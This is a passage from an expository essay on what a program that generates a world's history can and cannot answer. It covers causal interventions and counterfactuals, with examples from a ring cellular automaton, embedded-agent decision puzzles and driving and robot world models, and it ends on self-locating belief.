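where K, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the list when it receives n as input. The gap between two query classes is the length of the shortest program that prints the answers to Q₂ when it also receives the answers to Q₁:

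Δ(Q₂ | Q₁; M) = K(Ans_Q₂(M) | Ans_Q₁(M), n)

Emadi's simplest construction extends the pair of lamps to n lamps. A fair coin toss decides whether one lamp, the root, is on or off. Every other lamp copies one particular lamp, and the copying leads back to the root, so the wiring forms a tree. An observer sees all the lamps on half the time and all of them off the other half, whatever the tree. A program of fixed length can reproduce what the observer sees by tossing a coin and giving every lamp the result.

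Switching off one lamp by hand turns off every lamp that copies it, directly or through others, while the rest still come on half the time. Someone who knows the result of switching off each lamp can work out the whole tree. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, so specifying one takes about (n − 1) log₂ n bits. For eight lamps, that is 8⁷ = 2,097,152 trees and 21 bits. Nearly all large trees have a gap of order n log n, even though each lamp directly copies at most one other.

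A denser construction has a much larger gap. It has a root and two rows, A and B, of m lamps each, so n = 2m + 1. Every A lamp copies the root. A B lamp is on exactly when the root and all the A lamps connected to it are on. Whichever of the m² possible connections are present, all the lamps agree when nobody intervenes. Switching off an A lamp turns off the B lamps connected to it and leaves the others on half the time, so the answers about interventions reveal all m² connections. The gap is therefore of order n². With 1,001 lamps it is about 250,000 bits, compared with about 10,000 for a tree of the same size.

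Allowing some error doesn't help much. For any two different wirings, there is an intervention after which some lamp's probability of being on differs by one-half. Emadi showed that an observer who accepts any error below one-quarter in each distribution can still need about m² bits. Watching for longer doesn't help either, because the observations carry no information about the connections. An observer who thinks all wirings equally likely has at most a 2^(−m²) chance of guessing the right one. If she can experiment, she needs only m settings, since switching off each A lamp in turn reveals m connections at a time. In the worst case she needs all m, even if she chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the last.

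Some assumptions reduce the gap. In the lamp worlds the observer never sees an A lamp off while the root is on, so she can't learn what a B lamp would do then. If instead every combination of values sometimes occurs, each variable has its own independent noise, and she knows which variables are parents of which, a program of fixed length can compute the answers about interventions from the observations. If she doesn't know the parents, but the data show only the independences that the causal diagram implies, the gap can still be of order n log n, because n! orderings of the variables may fit the same observations. If hidden common causes affect pairs of variables, a gap of order n can remain even when she has the diagram.

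Emadi found similar gaps between interventions and counterfactuals. For example, X might be a fair coin, and Y either a second, hidden fair coin or the XOR of that coin with X. Either way, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever anyone does to X, so no experiment that sets variables can distinguish the two mechanisms. But if X had been different and the hidden coin had landed the same way, Y would have stayed the same under the first mechanism and flipped under the second. With m such pairs, someone who had the result of every possible experiment of this kind would still be missing m bits. Letting each Y depend on many of the X coins raises the gap to order n².

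The gap between observations and interventions can be large only if the world's wiring is irregular. Anyone who has a world's causal law and the distribution of its background variables can compute every answer about interventions, so the gap is never much larger than the length of a program containing both. The ring world's wiring fits in one line, and would even if the ring had a million cells. In a universe with short laws, then, little information may be missing. But the missing bits may still be hard to find, and a program that reproduces the history may contain none of them.

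Trained networks can also do well on observations and badly on interventions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples showing three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on shape in 26 per cent of cases, the same rate at which labels based on colour disagreed with labels based on shape. More images of the original kind couldn't have exposed the problem, because they never included the combinations that would reveal it.

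Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend choosing interventions on which the remaining candidate models disagree and discarding those that turn out wrong. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any intervention within a given cost would distinguish the candidates. If none of the original candidates was right, the method can certify a false conclusion. In one test, a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and twenty random checks refuted 69 per cent of the certificates covering interventions on that unit.

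### Intervening on a program

A generating program may be a long piece of code with loops and memory rather than a list of equations. Icard (2017) defined an intervention for programs of any kind in *From Programs to Causal Models*. Ibeling and Icard (2018) use the same definition in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, where they treat the program as a Turing machine whose tape squares hold the variables. An intervention holds chosen squares at chosen values while the program runs, and the program's attempts to write to those squares are ignored.

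*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) gives the example of a program that checks whether square 0 of its tape holds 1 and, if it does, writes 1 in square 1. On an empty tape, the program writes nothing. If someone holds square 0 at 1, both squares end up holding 1. So "if square 0 held 1, square 1 would too" is true of this program, although neither square holds 1 when it runs normally.

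Ibeling and Icard proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and intervention, whether the altered program will stop with a given result, except where the result contradicts the intervention. Altered programs can still carry out any computation, so an algorithm that always answered such questions could also solve the halting problem. As with prediction, the difficulty arises because the question sets no limit on the number of steps. A user who asks only about step 1,000 can make the change and run the program for 1,000 steps.

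Programs also break cautious monotonicity (also called composition), a rule that structural causal models obey. Suppose B and C would both be true if A were true. Under the rule, C would then also be true if A and B were true. This seems safe because B would have been true anyway, so making it true shouldn't change anything.

In Ibeling and Icard's counterexample, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each want to help if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. On hearing of the trouble, each checks once whether the other is on the way, sees nobody and starts to get ready, so both go. It is therefore true that if Alf were in trouble, both would help. It is also true that if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would not. Holding "Bea is helping" true from the start means that Cam sees her on her way when he checks, so he stays at home.

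Giving each variable a time would prevent this, because "Bea is helping at noon" and "Bea is helping at one o'clock" are different facts. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge this but think requiring times in every case is too strict. People rarely state them, and someone using a learned image generator may not know in what order it determines the parts of a picture. Ibeling and Icard may be right about ordinary speech, but an answer that depends on the timing is of little use to someone who doesn't know which timing it is based on.

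Ibeling also points out that a program can test whether anyone is holding a square fixed. It tries to change the square, then reads it to see whether the change took effect. The program can then behave differently under intervention even if the square is held at the value it would have had anyway.

### What exactly is changed?

The ring world has the same ambiguity. Someone who asks what would happen if cell 3 were 0 from time 0 might mean setting the cell to 0 once and then letting the rule update it, or keeping it at 0.

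| Time | No intervention | Cell 3 set to 0 once | Cell 3 held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10110100 | 10100100 | 10100100 |
| 1 | 00110011 | 00011011 | 00001011 |
| 2 | 11111111 | 10111011 | 10000011 |

At time 2, cells 0 to 2 are 111 if nobody interferes, 101 if somebody sets cell 3 once, and 100 if somebody holds it there. Icard's definition gives 100 if the program keeps each cell's current state in one tape square and overwrites it at every step. If the program uses a new square for each cell at each time, fixing the square for cell 3 at time 0 gives 101. So even with a formal definition of intervention, the answer depends on how the programmer arranged the memory.

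The kind of change also affects how much computation the answer takes. After a single change, the whole ring follows its usual rule again, so the user can treat the altered state as a new starting state and apply the usual shortcuts. The ring will certainly be empty four steps later. If somebody holds cell 3 at 0, that cell no longer follows the rule and the shortcut fails. In this case the ring isn't empty until time 6.

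A query about a summary can leave even more of the intervention unspecified. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a study of food and body weight in which a scientist replaces the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its total calories, counting four for each gram of carbohydrate or protein and nine for each gram of fat. Asking how a 500-calorie dish would affect weight doesn't specify what is in it, since 125 grams of carbohydrate and about 56 grams of fat both provide 500 calories. If these affect weight differently, the query has no single answer.

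A coarse-graining that predicts perfectly can therefore give wrong predictions about interventions. An observer who tracks only the ring's even-numbered cells at even-numbered times can predict them exactly in an undisturbed world, but her model has no variable for cell 3 at time 1. If someone sets that cell to 0, her model still predicts that cells 2 and 4 will hold 1 at time 2, but both will actually hold 0.

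### Two programs with the same output

The choice of program matters even when the query is exact. Suppose two programs print the history of the ring. The first applies the rule to each row to get the next. The second keeps the starting row and uses the shortcut for the rule to compute every later cell directly from it. Given the same starting state, both print the same rows.

Suppose we set cell 3 to 0 at time 1 in both programs. The first program uses that value to compute cells 2 and 4 at time 2, so both change from 1 to 0. The second program computes cell 2 from cells 0 and 4 of the starting row, and cell 4 from cells 2 and 6. It never reads the altered value, so neither cell changes.

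*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) calls two programs weakly equivalent if they produce the same output when nobody intervenes, and equivalent if they also produce the same output under every computable intervention. The two ring programs are only weakly equivalent.

Ibeling and Icard also identified a class of programs in which each program gives the same answers under every intervention as some computable structural causal model, and vice versa. These programs write each variable only once, always produce an answer, and have an order in time that every influence follows. Holding a variable at the value it would have taken anyway makes no difference to them, which excludes the program about Alf's neighbours.

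Both ring programs can meet these conditions, so each corresponds to a structural causal model, but the two models differ. In one, cell 3 at time 1 affects its neighbours, and in the other it affects nothing. A program that meets the conditions could therefore be a causal model of some world without being a causal model of this one.

Choosing the shortest program doesn't solve the problem. If the ring starts at 00000000, it stays empty forever, and the shortest program for its history just prints 0s. That program doesn't contain the XOR rule, because it can print the history without it. If someone set cell 3 to 1, cells 2 and 4 in the world would become 1 at the next step, but the program would go on printing 0s. We couldn't work out from the history which rule to add, because eight of the sixteen possible rules for two neighbours keep an empty ring empty.

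### Is one program privileged?

An intervention can show whether the row-by-row program is better than the direct one. If an experimenter can change cell 3 of the ring at time 1, she will see whether cells 2 and 4 change. One program will give the right answer and the other the wrong one. Such experiments can identify only a group of programs that agree under every intervention, so it doesn't matter whether the code uses one loop or two.

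Assumptions about the form of the law can sometimes replace the experiment. Suppose the observer assumes that every cell follows the same rule at every time, and that a cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours one step earlier. Such a rule must give a result for each of the eight combinations of three cells. All eight occur in the history that begins with 10110100, so she can read the complete rule from it. Her assumptions exclude the direct program, in which the cells at time 2 depend on those at time 0 but not on those at time 1. Ibeling and Icard prove that if each variable depends only on variables one step earlier, any influence over a longer period passes through a variable at some time in between.

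But those assumptions came from her, not from the history. In a ring where every cell copies its left-hand neighbour, the pattern moves one place to the right at each step. One program starts with the first row and shifts it right a thousand times. Another starts with the last row and shifts it left to fill in the earlier ones. Both are short, follow one rule throughout and use only neighbouring cells. If someone changes a cell at time 500, the first program changes the later rows and the second changes the earlier ones. The rows and the length of the code give no reason to prefer the first program. Almost everyone would still prefer it, but only because they already believe that causes come before their effects.

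A more radical argument is that a complete world doesn't allow interventions. If a program contains everything that exists, there is nobody outside it to change a cell, and anyone who changes a cell from inside is already part of the history. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the philosopher Tim Maudlin has expressed doubts about whether the interventional level is meaningful. A defender of interventions can reply that a law usually gives a result for every state, including those that never occur, and that physicists routinely use laws this way. That seems right for a program that contains such a law. However, the reply assumes that the program's rule is the world's law, and the program that prints only 0s shows that a program can reproduce the history perfectly even if its rule is not that law.

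Anyone who can experiment, or who has good reason to think that influences are local and run forward in time, therefore has reason to prefer the row-by-row program for predicting interventions. Having only the history, or the shortest code for it, doesn't guarantee that this program's predictions about interventions are correct.

### When the change is the agent's own action

An agent deciding what to do needs answers about interventions on one variable, its own action. A deterministic program that contains the agent and gives the initial state already determines what the agent will do. The agent must still compare that action with others that the program rules out.

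Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose that it can reason about its own code and works out what it is going to do. To evaluate the other action, it might use the ordinary formula for conditional probability:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

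If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, both the top and bottom of the fraction are 0, so the formula gives no answer.

Using logic in place of probability gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are true. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for proofs about what it would get from each action. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. If it finds none in the time available, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, given enough time, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

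To see why, let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that S has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it and, since 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
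4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a logic can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S itself. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and thinking longer doesn't help, because taking the $5 makes the statement about the $10 true.

One of several proposed repairs is to have the agent look for short proofs about both actions first. In this simple case, it would quickly prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated world with the same payoffs, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

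Another repair is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, since any real machine's hardware can fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the answers may still be unreasonable. Suppose that an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will then expect going right to be a disaster, because it is considering only cases in which its circuits are damaged. It may always go left for this reason, even though it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

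The agent could instead use epsilon-exploration, which means occasionally trying every action at moments it can't predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what the $10 is worth. However, it learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, and the result may be different when the action is part of its normal behaviour. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare, random theft may be profitable because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

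Icard's definition seems to suggest a simpler solution. We hold the agent's action at "take the $10", ignore whatever the agent's code tries to write there, and run the rest of the program. The program returns $10, and we need no false statement about the agent's behaviour. But we must first identify which variable is the agent's action and which code belongs to the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant remark that someone who imagines plugging different agents into a problem has already made this division, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent has to make the division from inside the world, and the world's program need not label any of its parts as the agent.

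There isn't always a single place to intervene, either. Suppose two robots run the same code, have had the same experiences and face the same choice. If we hold the first robot's movement fixed and leave everything else alone, the second robot does what it would have done anyway. If we instead fix the result of the calculation that both robots perform, they change together. A robot may reach opposite decisions depending on which intervention it considers, and even with the complete program of its world, it still has to decide which one its choice amounts to.

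## Can the program say what would have happened otherwise?

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug wants to know what it will do to patients like this one. If the patient takes it and dies, his family may ask whether he would have lived without it. Their question is a counterfactual about this particular patient, with whatever hidden condition he had. His death is evidence about that condition, so an answer that ignores the death doesn't answer the family's question, though it may answer the doctor's well.

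Pearl's method for answering such a question from a structural causal model has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances, which are the values of the model's background variables.
2. Action: make the change, by replacing the mechanism for the changed variable with a constant.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forwards from the inferred circumstances.

If e stands for what happened and u for the background variables, the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x is

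P(yₓ | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) × [1 if the altered model gives y from u, otherwise 0]

An intervention query uses the same sum with P(u) in place of P(u | e).

### A counterfactual in the ring

Suppose an observer knows the ring world's rule, sees cells 0, 1 and 2, and thinks all 256 starting states are equally likely. She wants to know what cell 1 would hold at time 2 if someone had set cell 3 to 0 at the start. After two steps of the rule, cell 1 holds x7 XOR x3. With x3 set to 0, the answer is x7, the starting value of cell 7, which she can't see.

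Her first reading, 101 at time 0, gives her cells 0 to 2 but no information about cell 7, so the chance that cell 1 would hold 1 at time 2 is one-half. Her readings are the same as when she worked out the starting state, and from the second, 001 at time 1, she learns that x7 is 0. Cell 1 would therefore certainly have held 0 at time 2. It actually holds 1 then, so the change would have made a difference.

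She didn't need to infer the whole starting state. Eight starting states are still possible after her second reading, but they differ only in cells 4, 5 and 6, which can't affect cell 1 by time 2.

She had to use her readings before changing cell 3, because they are evidence about the world as it was. Her second reading also showed that cell 3 actually started at 1. If she had set it to 0 first and then looked for starting states that gave her readings, she would have found none, because cell 2 would then have held 0 at time 1.

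Sometimes she can answer without working out a hidden cell's value. Suppose she watches cells 2, 3 and 4 instead, reads 110 at time 0 and 111 at time 2, and asks what cell 4 would have held at time 2 if cell 2 had started at 0. Cell 4 at time 2 is x2 XOR x6. She could work out that x6 is 0 and then compute the answer, 0. But changing x2 flips this value whatever x6 is, so she can just flip the 1 she saw. This works because the rule is additive. If each cell took the AND of its neighbours, changing one neighbour would matter only when the other held 1, and she would have to work out what the hidden cell held.

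### When a rerun is enough

Someone with a deterministic program that contains both the law and the initial state has no hidden circumstances to infer, and she learns nothing from the observed history because her program already implies it. She answers a counterfactual as she would an intervention query, by rerunning the program with a change. She sets cell 3 to 0 in the starting state, applies the rule twice and reads 0 in cell 1. As with interventions, the answer is right only if the program's mechanisms match the world's, and they may not match even if the program produces the correct history.

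If the law involves chance, she can still use reruns if she has a record of the random numbers. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, apply this idea to interactive video world models, which generate video step by step in response to a user's actions. Each new frame depends on the earlier frames, the latest action and some random noise:

xₖ₊₁ = G(x₀ … xₖ, aₖ, εₖ)

To find out what would have happened if the user had turned left at step 50, one can keep the frames up to that point, change the actions and reuse the noise from the original run. Because the model generated the original video, the noise is "stored, not inferred", and abduction is exact.

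Ma and colleagues attach each piece of noise to a time step, so step 80 of the new run uses the noise from step 80 of the old one. If a program instead took its random numbers from a single stream, turning left could make it draw one extra number, every later event would then get a different number, and the weather might change because the user had turned left. With matched noise, any difference in a part of the scene that the change couldn't have reached comes from the model's error, not chance. So far they have illustrated the method only in a small grid world.

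For a video the model generated, the counterfactual answer is exact if the noise was stored. A person who films an actual street has no record of the noise and must infer what she can from the film. Counterfactuals are therefore harder to compute than interventions only when the state or the noise is uncertain. The extra work is state estimation, which can be far harder than running a program forwards.

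Programmers can rearrange this work, but they can't always avoid it. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) compares methods for ProbLog, a language of logical rules with probabilities. Following Pearl's steps directly means storing a full probability distribution over the hidden causes. A "twin network" avoids this by making two copies of the program that share the same hidden causes. In the ring world, the user would have two rings whose starting states agree except at cell 3. She would keep only the starting states that reproduce her readings in the first ring, then look at cell 1 in the second. She would still have to do inference, but as an ordinary probability query about a program twice as large.

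Habib and colleagues instead rewrite a single copy so that the rules that used the changed variable use its imposed value. This reduced inference time by about 35 per cent compared with twin networks. But the first ring query needs two variables for cell 2 at time 1, because the cell held 1 but would have held 0, and a single copy has only one. The saving is therefore possible only when the change couldn't have affected the evidence.

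### Is there any model that fits?

Someone may have no model, only a list of statements she thinks are true, such as that at least 30 per cent of the unvaccinated patients who died would have lived if vaccinated. She can then ask whether any structural causal model makes all her statements true together. This is the satisfiability problem, and *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) works out how hard it is at each level of Pearl's hierarchy. The results don't cover how hard it is to query a model that one already has.

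The difficulty depends on what the statements may contain. Each entry in the table gives the class for which the problem is complete.

| The statements may contain | Observation | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and sums written out in full | NP | NP | NP |
| The same, with a summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products as well, written out in full | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
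| Products, with a summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

A summation sign lets a short statement stand for an exponentially long one. In the second row, the observation-level problem is like finding a good proposal when checking each one requires counting how many of a huge number of combinations pass a test. NEXP allows exponentially long proposals and exponential time to check them. ∃ℝ contains problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and succ-∃ℝ is its counterpart for exponentially long systems with short descriptions.

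The problems in the second row get harder from left to right because the checker has to store more. A basic statement about an intervention concerns one altered world, so the checker can go through the interventions one at a time and keep only running totals. A counterfactual statement can compare several altered worlds with the same background conditions, so the checker may need to store the entire model, which can be exponentially large.

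This increase depends on the widely held assumption that the three classes are different. It also disappears in the last two rows, where multiplication makes observational statements as hard as counterfactual ones. So the results don't show that counterfactual reasoning is always harder. They also don't affect someone who has the ring world's program and initial state, because she isn't searching for a model and can answer her query by applying the rule twice.

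### Models that no experiment can tell apart

The observer of the ring could trust her counterfactual because she knew the law. Experiments alone may not reveal enough of the law, however many she runs. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives a very small example, in which a robot can push a block with its left or right hand and U is random noise that follows a bell curve centred on 0. In the first model, the block ends up U centimetres beyond its target whichever hand the robot uses. In the second, it ends up U centimetres beyond the target after a left-handed push and −U centimetres beyond it after a right-handed one.

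Since the bell curve is symmetric, U and −U have the same distribution. Each hand therefore gives the same spread of results in both models, and no number of trials will distinguish the models if the robot uses one hand per trial. But if a left-handed push leaves the block 2 centimetres too far, the models differ on what the right hand would have done. In the first, the block would have ended up in the same place, while in the second it would have stopped 2 centimetres short. Emadi's coins also agree on every intervention but differ on counterfactuals.

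The difference affects how often a change of plan does harm. Suppose further is better. Switching from the left hand to the right changes nothing in the first model, but in the second it makes things worse whenever U is positive, or half the time. The average effect is zero in both. Yang and colleagues want a robot to reject a new plan if it would too often do worse than the old one in the same situation, and trials of each hand don't determine how often that happens. They have designed experiments to test their system but have not reported results.

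A sceptic may object that it is pointless to ask which model is right if no experiment could show it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) strengthens that premise by proving that the ambiguity remains even for a model that fits the data perfectly. Suppose a model has a formula for each action that turns noise into an outcome. Relabelling the noise for one action, by swapping U and −U for example, leaves every prediction the same but changes which outcome of that action goes with which outcome of the other. More data or a larger model can't help, because both labellings fit equally well.

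However, what counts as untestable depends on what the experimenter can measure. In a deterministic world, noise is a part of the state that nobody has looked at. The hidden circumstance in the first ring query was cell 7, and someone who could see that cell could check what it did. If U comes from the friction of the table, the two models disagree about how friction affects a right-handed push, and an experimenter who could reproduce that friction could test which is right. *Counterfactual World Models* lists other sources of the missing information: a simulator that can replay an event with a different action, a known mechanism, repeated trials while a disturbance lasts, or assumptions about how the disturbance acts.

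The objection is more convincing if U is pure chance. Two programs could then use their random numbers differently and still agree about everything that anyone could observe or bring about. It is hard to see what would make one of them rather than the other right about what would have happened otherwise.

Shared noise can help even a planner who cares only about averages. If she tests two plans under the same simulated conditions, luck that affects both equally cancels out when she compares them. Yang and colleagues show that if the two plans' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, she needs only a tenth as many runs to compare them with the same accuracy as she would with independent noise.

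### Predicting a drive that didn't happen

Driving world models generate the video that a car's camera would record if the car followed a given path. The developers of several such models have claimed that their models can make counterfactual predictions. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual procedure answers a question other than the counterfactual one.

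In their example, a car with a camera approaches a junction, and a red car then emerges from a side street. What would the camera have recorded if the first car had accelerated? In the usual procedure, the model receives the video from before the red car appeared, H, and the new path, a′. It never receives the rest of the recording, F⁺, in which the red car appears. So it computes the first of these distributions when the question calls for the second:

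p(Y | H, a′)  and  p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

The red car was about to emerge, and accelerating would not have prevented that. A video without the car is therefore wrong as a counterfactual, though it may be a reasonable prediction from H.

Nobody can film the same moment on a real road twice, so Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator, which can rerun a scene with a change to produce the right answer. For each of 186 test cases, they recorded the original drive, the same world with the camera car driving differently (the true counterfactual), and a version of that second run without the event. They scored each model's video from 0, for matching the run without the event, to 1, for matching the true counterfactual. A score of 0.5 means the video was equally similar to both.

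They also supplied the missing evidence, using a method that estimates the distance to everything visible in the rest of the recording, works out how it would look from the new camera position, and leaves the world model to fill the gaps. The method needs no retraining. The ranges below cover two ways of measuring similarity.

| World model | Usual procedure | With the rest of the recording |
|---|---|---|
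| Vista | 0.33–0.38 | 0.65–0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.24–0.31 | 0.64–0.67 |

The improvement was greatest when a vehicle emerged from a side street. These cases were the cleanest test because the event first became visible after H. On one measure, Vista's score in these cases rose from 0.29 to 0.75.

The results support the diagnosis that the models lacked evidence, but they don't show that the models can do abduction. When Zhang and colleagues pasted the repositioned images onto the usual prediction, the scores were already between 0.65 and 0.68. Geometry had recovered nearly all of the event, and the world models mainly made the video look better. The tests also covered only one second after the change, and the other vehicles followed scripts. Over a longer period, other drivers would react to the camera car, so copying their recorded movements would give the wrong answer. *Towards Interactive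 Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, likewise describes current interactive models as relying mainly on statistical correlations rather than explicit counterfactual mechanisms.

### Reusing the surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* describes a case in which a much simpler form of abduction is enough. A boat chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. A model trained on past trips can predict where the boat will end up on average, but not which current it will meet. Once the boat has arrived, the difference between its actual and predicted positions shows how far the current pushed it. If z is the observed outcome of heading a, and μ(a) is the model's prediction for that heading, the estimate for another heading a′ is

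z + μ(a′) − μ(a)

The observer of the ring did the same when she flipped the 1 she had seen. She took the actual outcome and added the effect of the change, without identifying the hidden cause. The estimate is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add together. If the two act as separate forces, as a propeller and a current do, the estimate is approximately right over short periods, because each can alter the other's effect only by first moving the boat. As the period gets shorter, the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect shrinks with the square of the duration.

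The researchers tested this on rendered images from physical simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, with hidden disturbances such as an offset in a motor's target. They measured how much of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained. On four simulators, the trained models explained 38 to 46 per cent without the observed outcome and 86 to 96 per cent with it.

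A third predictor was given the true simulator and its complete state before the action, but neither the disturbance nor the outcome. It explained only about half of the variation on those four simulators, much less than the imperfect model that was given the outcome. The gap depends partly on how strong the researchers made the disturbances.

They then tested whether each method could find, after the event, an action that would have reached a given goal. Across five simulators, the corrected models succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 14 to 23 per cent for a planner that was given the true simulator but not the outcome. A planner that was given both the simulator and the true disturbance succeeded every time, since it could find the answer by rerunning the event.

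The correction fails when the effect of an action depends strongly on the disturbance. A worn motor that delivers only part of each command affects large commands more than small ones, so the error from one command doesn't carry over to another. With this kind of fault, the corrected models explained at most 11 per cent of the variation, while the uncorrected ones explained 41 to 42 per cent. Contact causes a similar problem, because a small disturbance can decide whether a pusher touches a block. In those tests, the correction did worse than ignoring the outcome, even when the researchers used exact averages from the simulator.

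Knowing what would have worked last time helps with the next attempt only if the circumstances last. When the same fault persisted for three consecutive steps, reusing the error raised success rates from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When each step had a new disturbance, reusing it changed success rates by −4 to +6 percentage points.

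## Can the program say where the asker is?

An observer who has the ring world's rule and its full starting state, 10110100, can work out what every cell holds at every time. Suppose she also knows that it is time 0, but not which three cells are in front of her. She reads 101. This pattern occurs twice in the starting state, centred on cell 1 and on cell 4. Her program gives 00110011 as the next state, so she will read 001 next if she is at cell 1 and 100 if she is at cell 4. She can predict every cell but not her own next reading, because she lacks one bit of information, namely which of the two cells she is at.

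Before she looked, she could have been at any of eight cells, so she needed three bits to locate herself. Reading 101 gave her two of them. Reading 110, which occurs only once at time 0, would have given her all three. She can get the last bit by waiting a step, since the two possible next readings differ, but by then she no longer needs the prediction. Unlike someone estimating the state, she already knows what the unseen cells hold, so no further fact about them would help her.

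### Knowing everything except one's place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* defines its subject as beliefs about one's own position in the world, as opposed to how the world is in itself. In 1979 the philosopher John Perry used a story to show that these beliefs can affect what a person does. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until Perry realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

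Perry called "I" an essential indexical. If we replace it with a description, such as "the shopper with the torn sack", we can no longer explain why he stopped, because he might not have realized that the description applied to him. The same goes for "here" and "now".

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, quotes another of Perry's stories. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he may not realize that the biography is about him or that he is on the sixth floor. Lewis remarks that the library seems to have no maps with a dot marked "location of this map". If such a map were moved, only its dot would become incorrect.

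Lingens might still have more to learn about the library, so Lewis devised a case in which nothing is left to learn about the world. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which possible world they inhabit. Lewis defined a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so the gods know every true proposition. Yet neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something that is not a proposition in Lewis's sense.

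Lewis concluded that the gods do not know their own properties. He defined a property as a set of possible individuals, so "living on the tallest mountain" can be true of one god and false of the other in the same world. Someone who believes an ordinary proposition also ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it is true. Lewis therefore proposed to treat every belief as ascribing a property to oneself.

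Someone with unlimited computing power and a program containing both the law and the initial state would be in the position of the gods. The program can describe the world completely without specifying which part of it she is. Adding everyone's beliefs would not help, because the gods already know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and what each believes about it.

### Replies to Lewis

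Lewis considered one possible source of the gods' trouble, that they may see every part of their world equally well and so have no viewpoint from which to recognize themselves. Lingens does have a viewpoint. If he learns from his books that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, he knows who and where he is. The observer who reads 110 on the ring at time 0 can locate itself in the same way. Lewis replied that Lingens relied on a belief about what he himself was seeing, which was already a belief about his own position. Neither the books nor the generating program could have supplied that belief.

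Stalnaker replies, as Schwarz explains it, that the gods' description is incomplete. It includes every qualitative truth, such as that somebody lives on the tallest mountain and throws manna, but omits which particular individual that is. Philosophers call the property of being a particular individual a haecceity. Once the description includes the fact that the god on the tallest mountain has haecceity H, and this god knows that H is his own, he must know where he lives.

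This preserves the idea that all knowledge is about which world is actual, but it doesn't help the user of a generating program. The ring's history is a pattern of 0s and 1s, and to include haecceities a programmer would have to add labels for the observers. An observer would then need to know which label was hers, and on Stalnaker's account she already has that knowledge when she consults the program.

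Ninan writes in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that, on the received view, self-locating attitudes pose a special challenge to theories of belief. Sceptics think these attitudes are only one instance of a more general problem. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although Superman is Clark Kent, and Perry's ignorance about the shopper looks similar. Even if the sceptics are right about what beliefs are, the ring observer's difficulty remains. Two observers with the same program need different answers to "What will I see next?", so the program alone can't determine the answer.

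### Why a larger world can predict less

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argued that scientists should take self-location into account when comparing theories of the universe. He began with how these theories have expanded. A young child thinks she is the centre of the world, so her own position is always (0, 0, 0). Geocentric astronomers put the Earth at the centre instead. Copernicus described the Earth as one planet among several, later astronomers recognised the Sun as one star among billions, and some physicists now propose that our universe is one of many.

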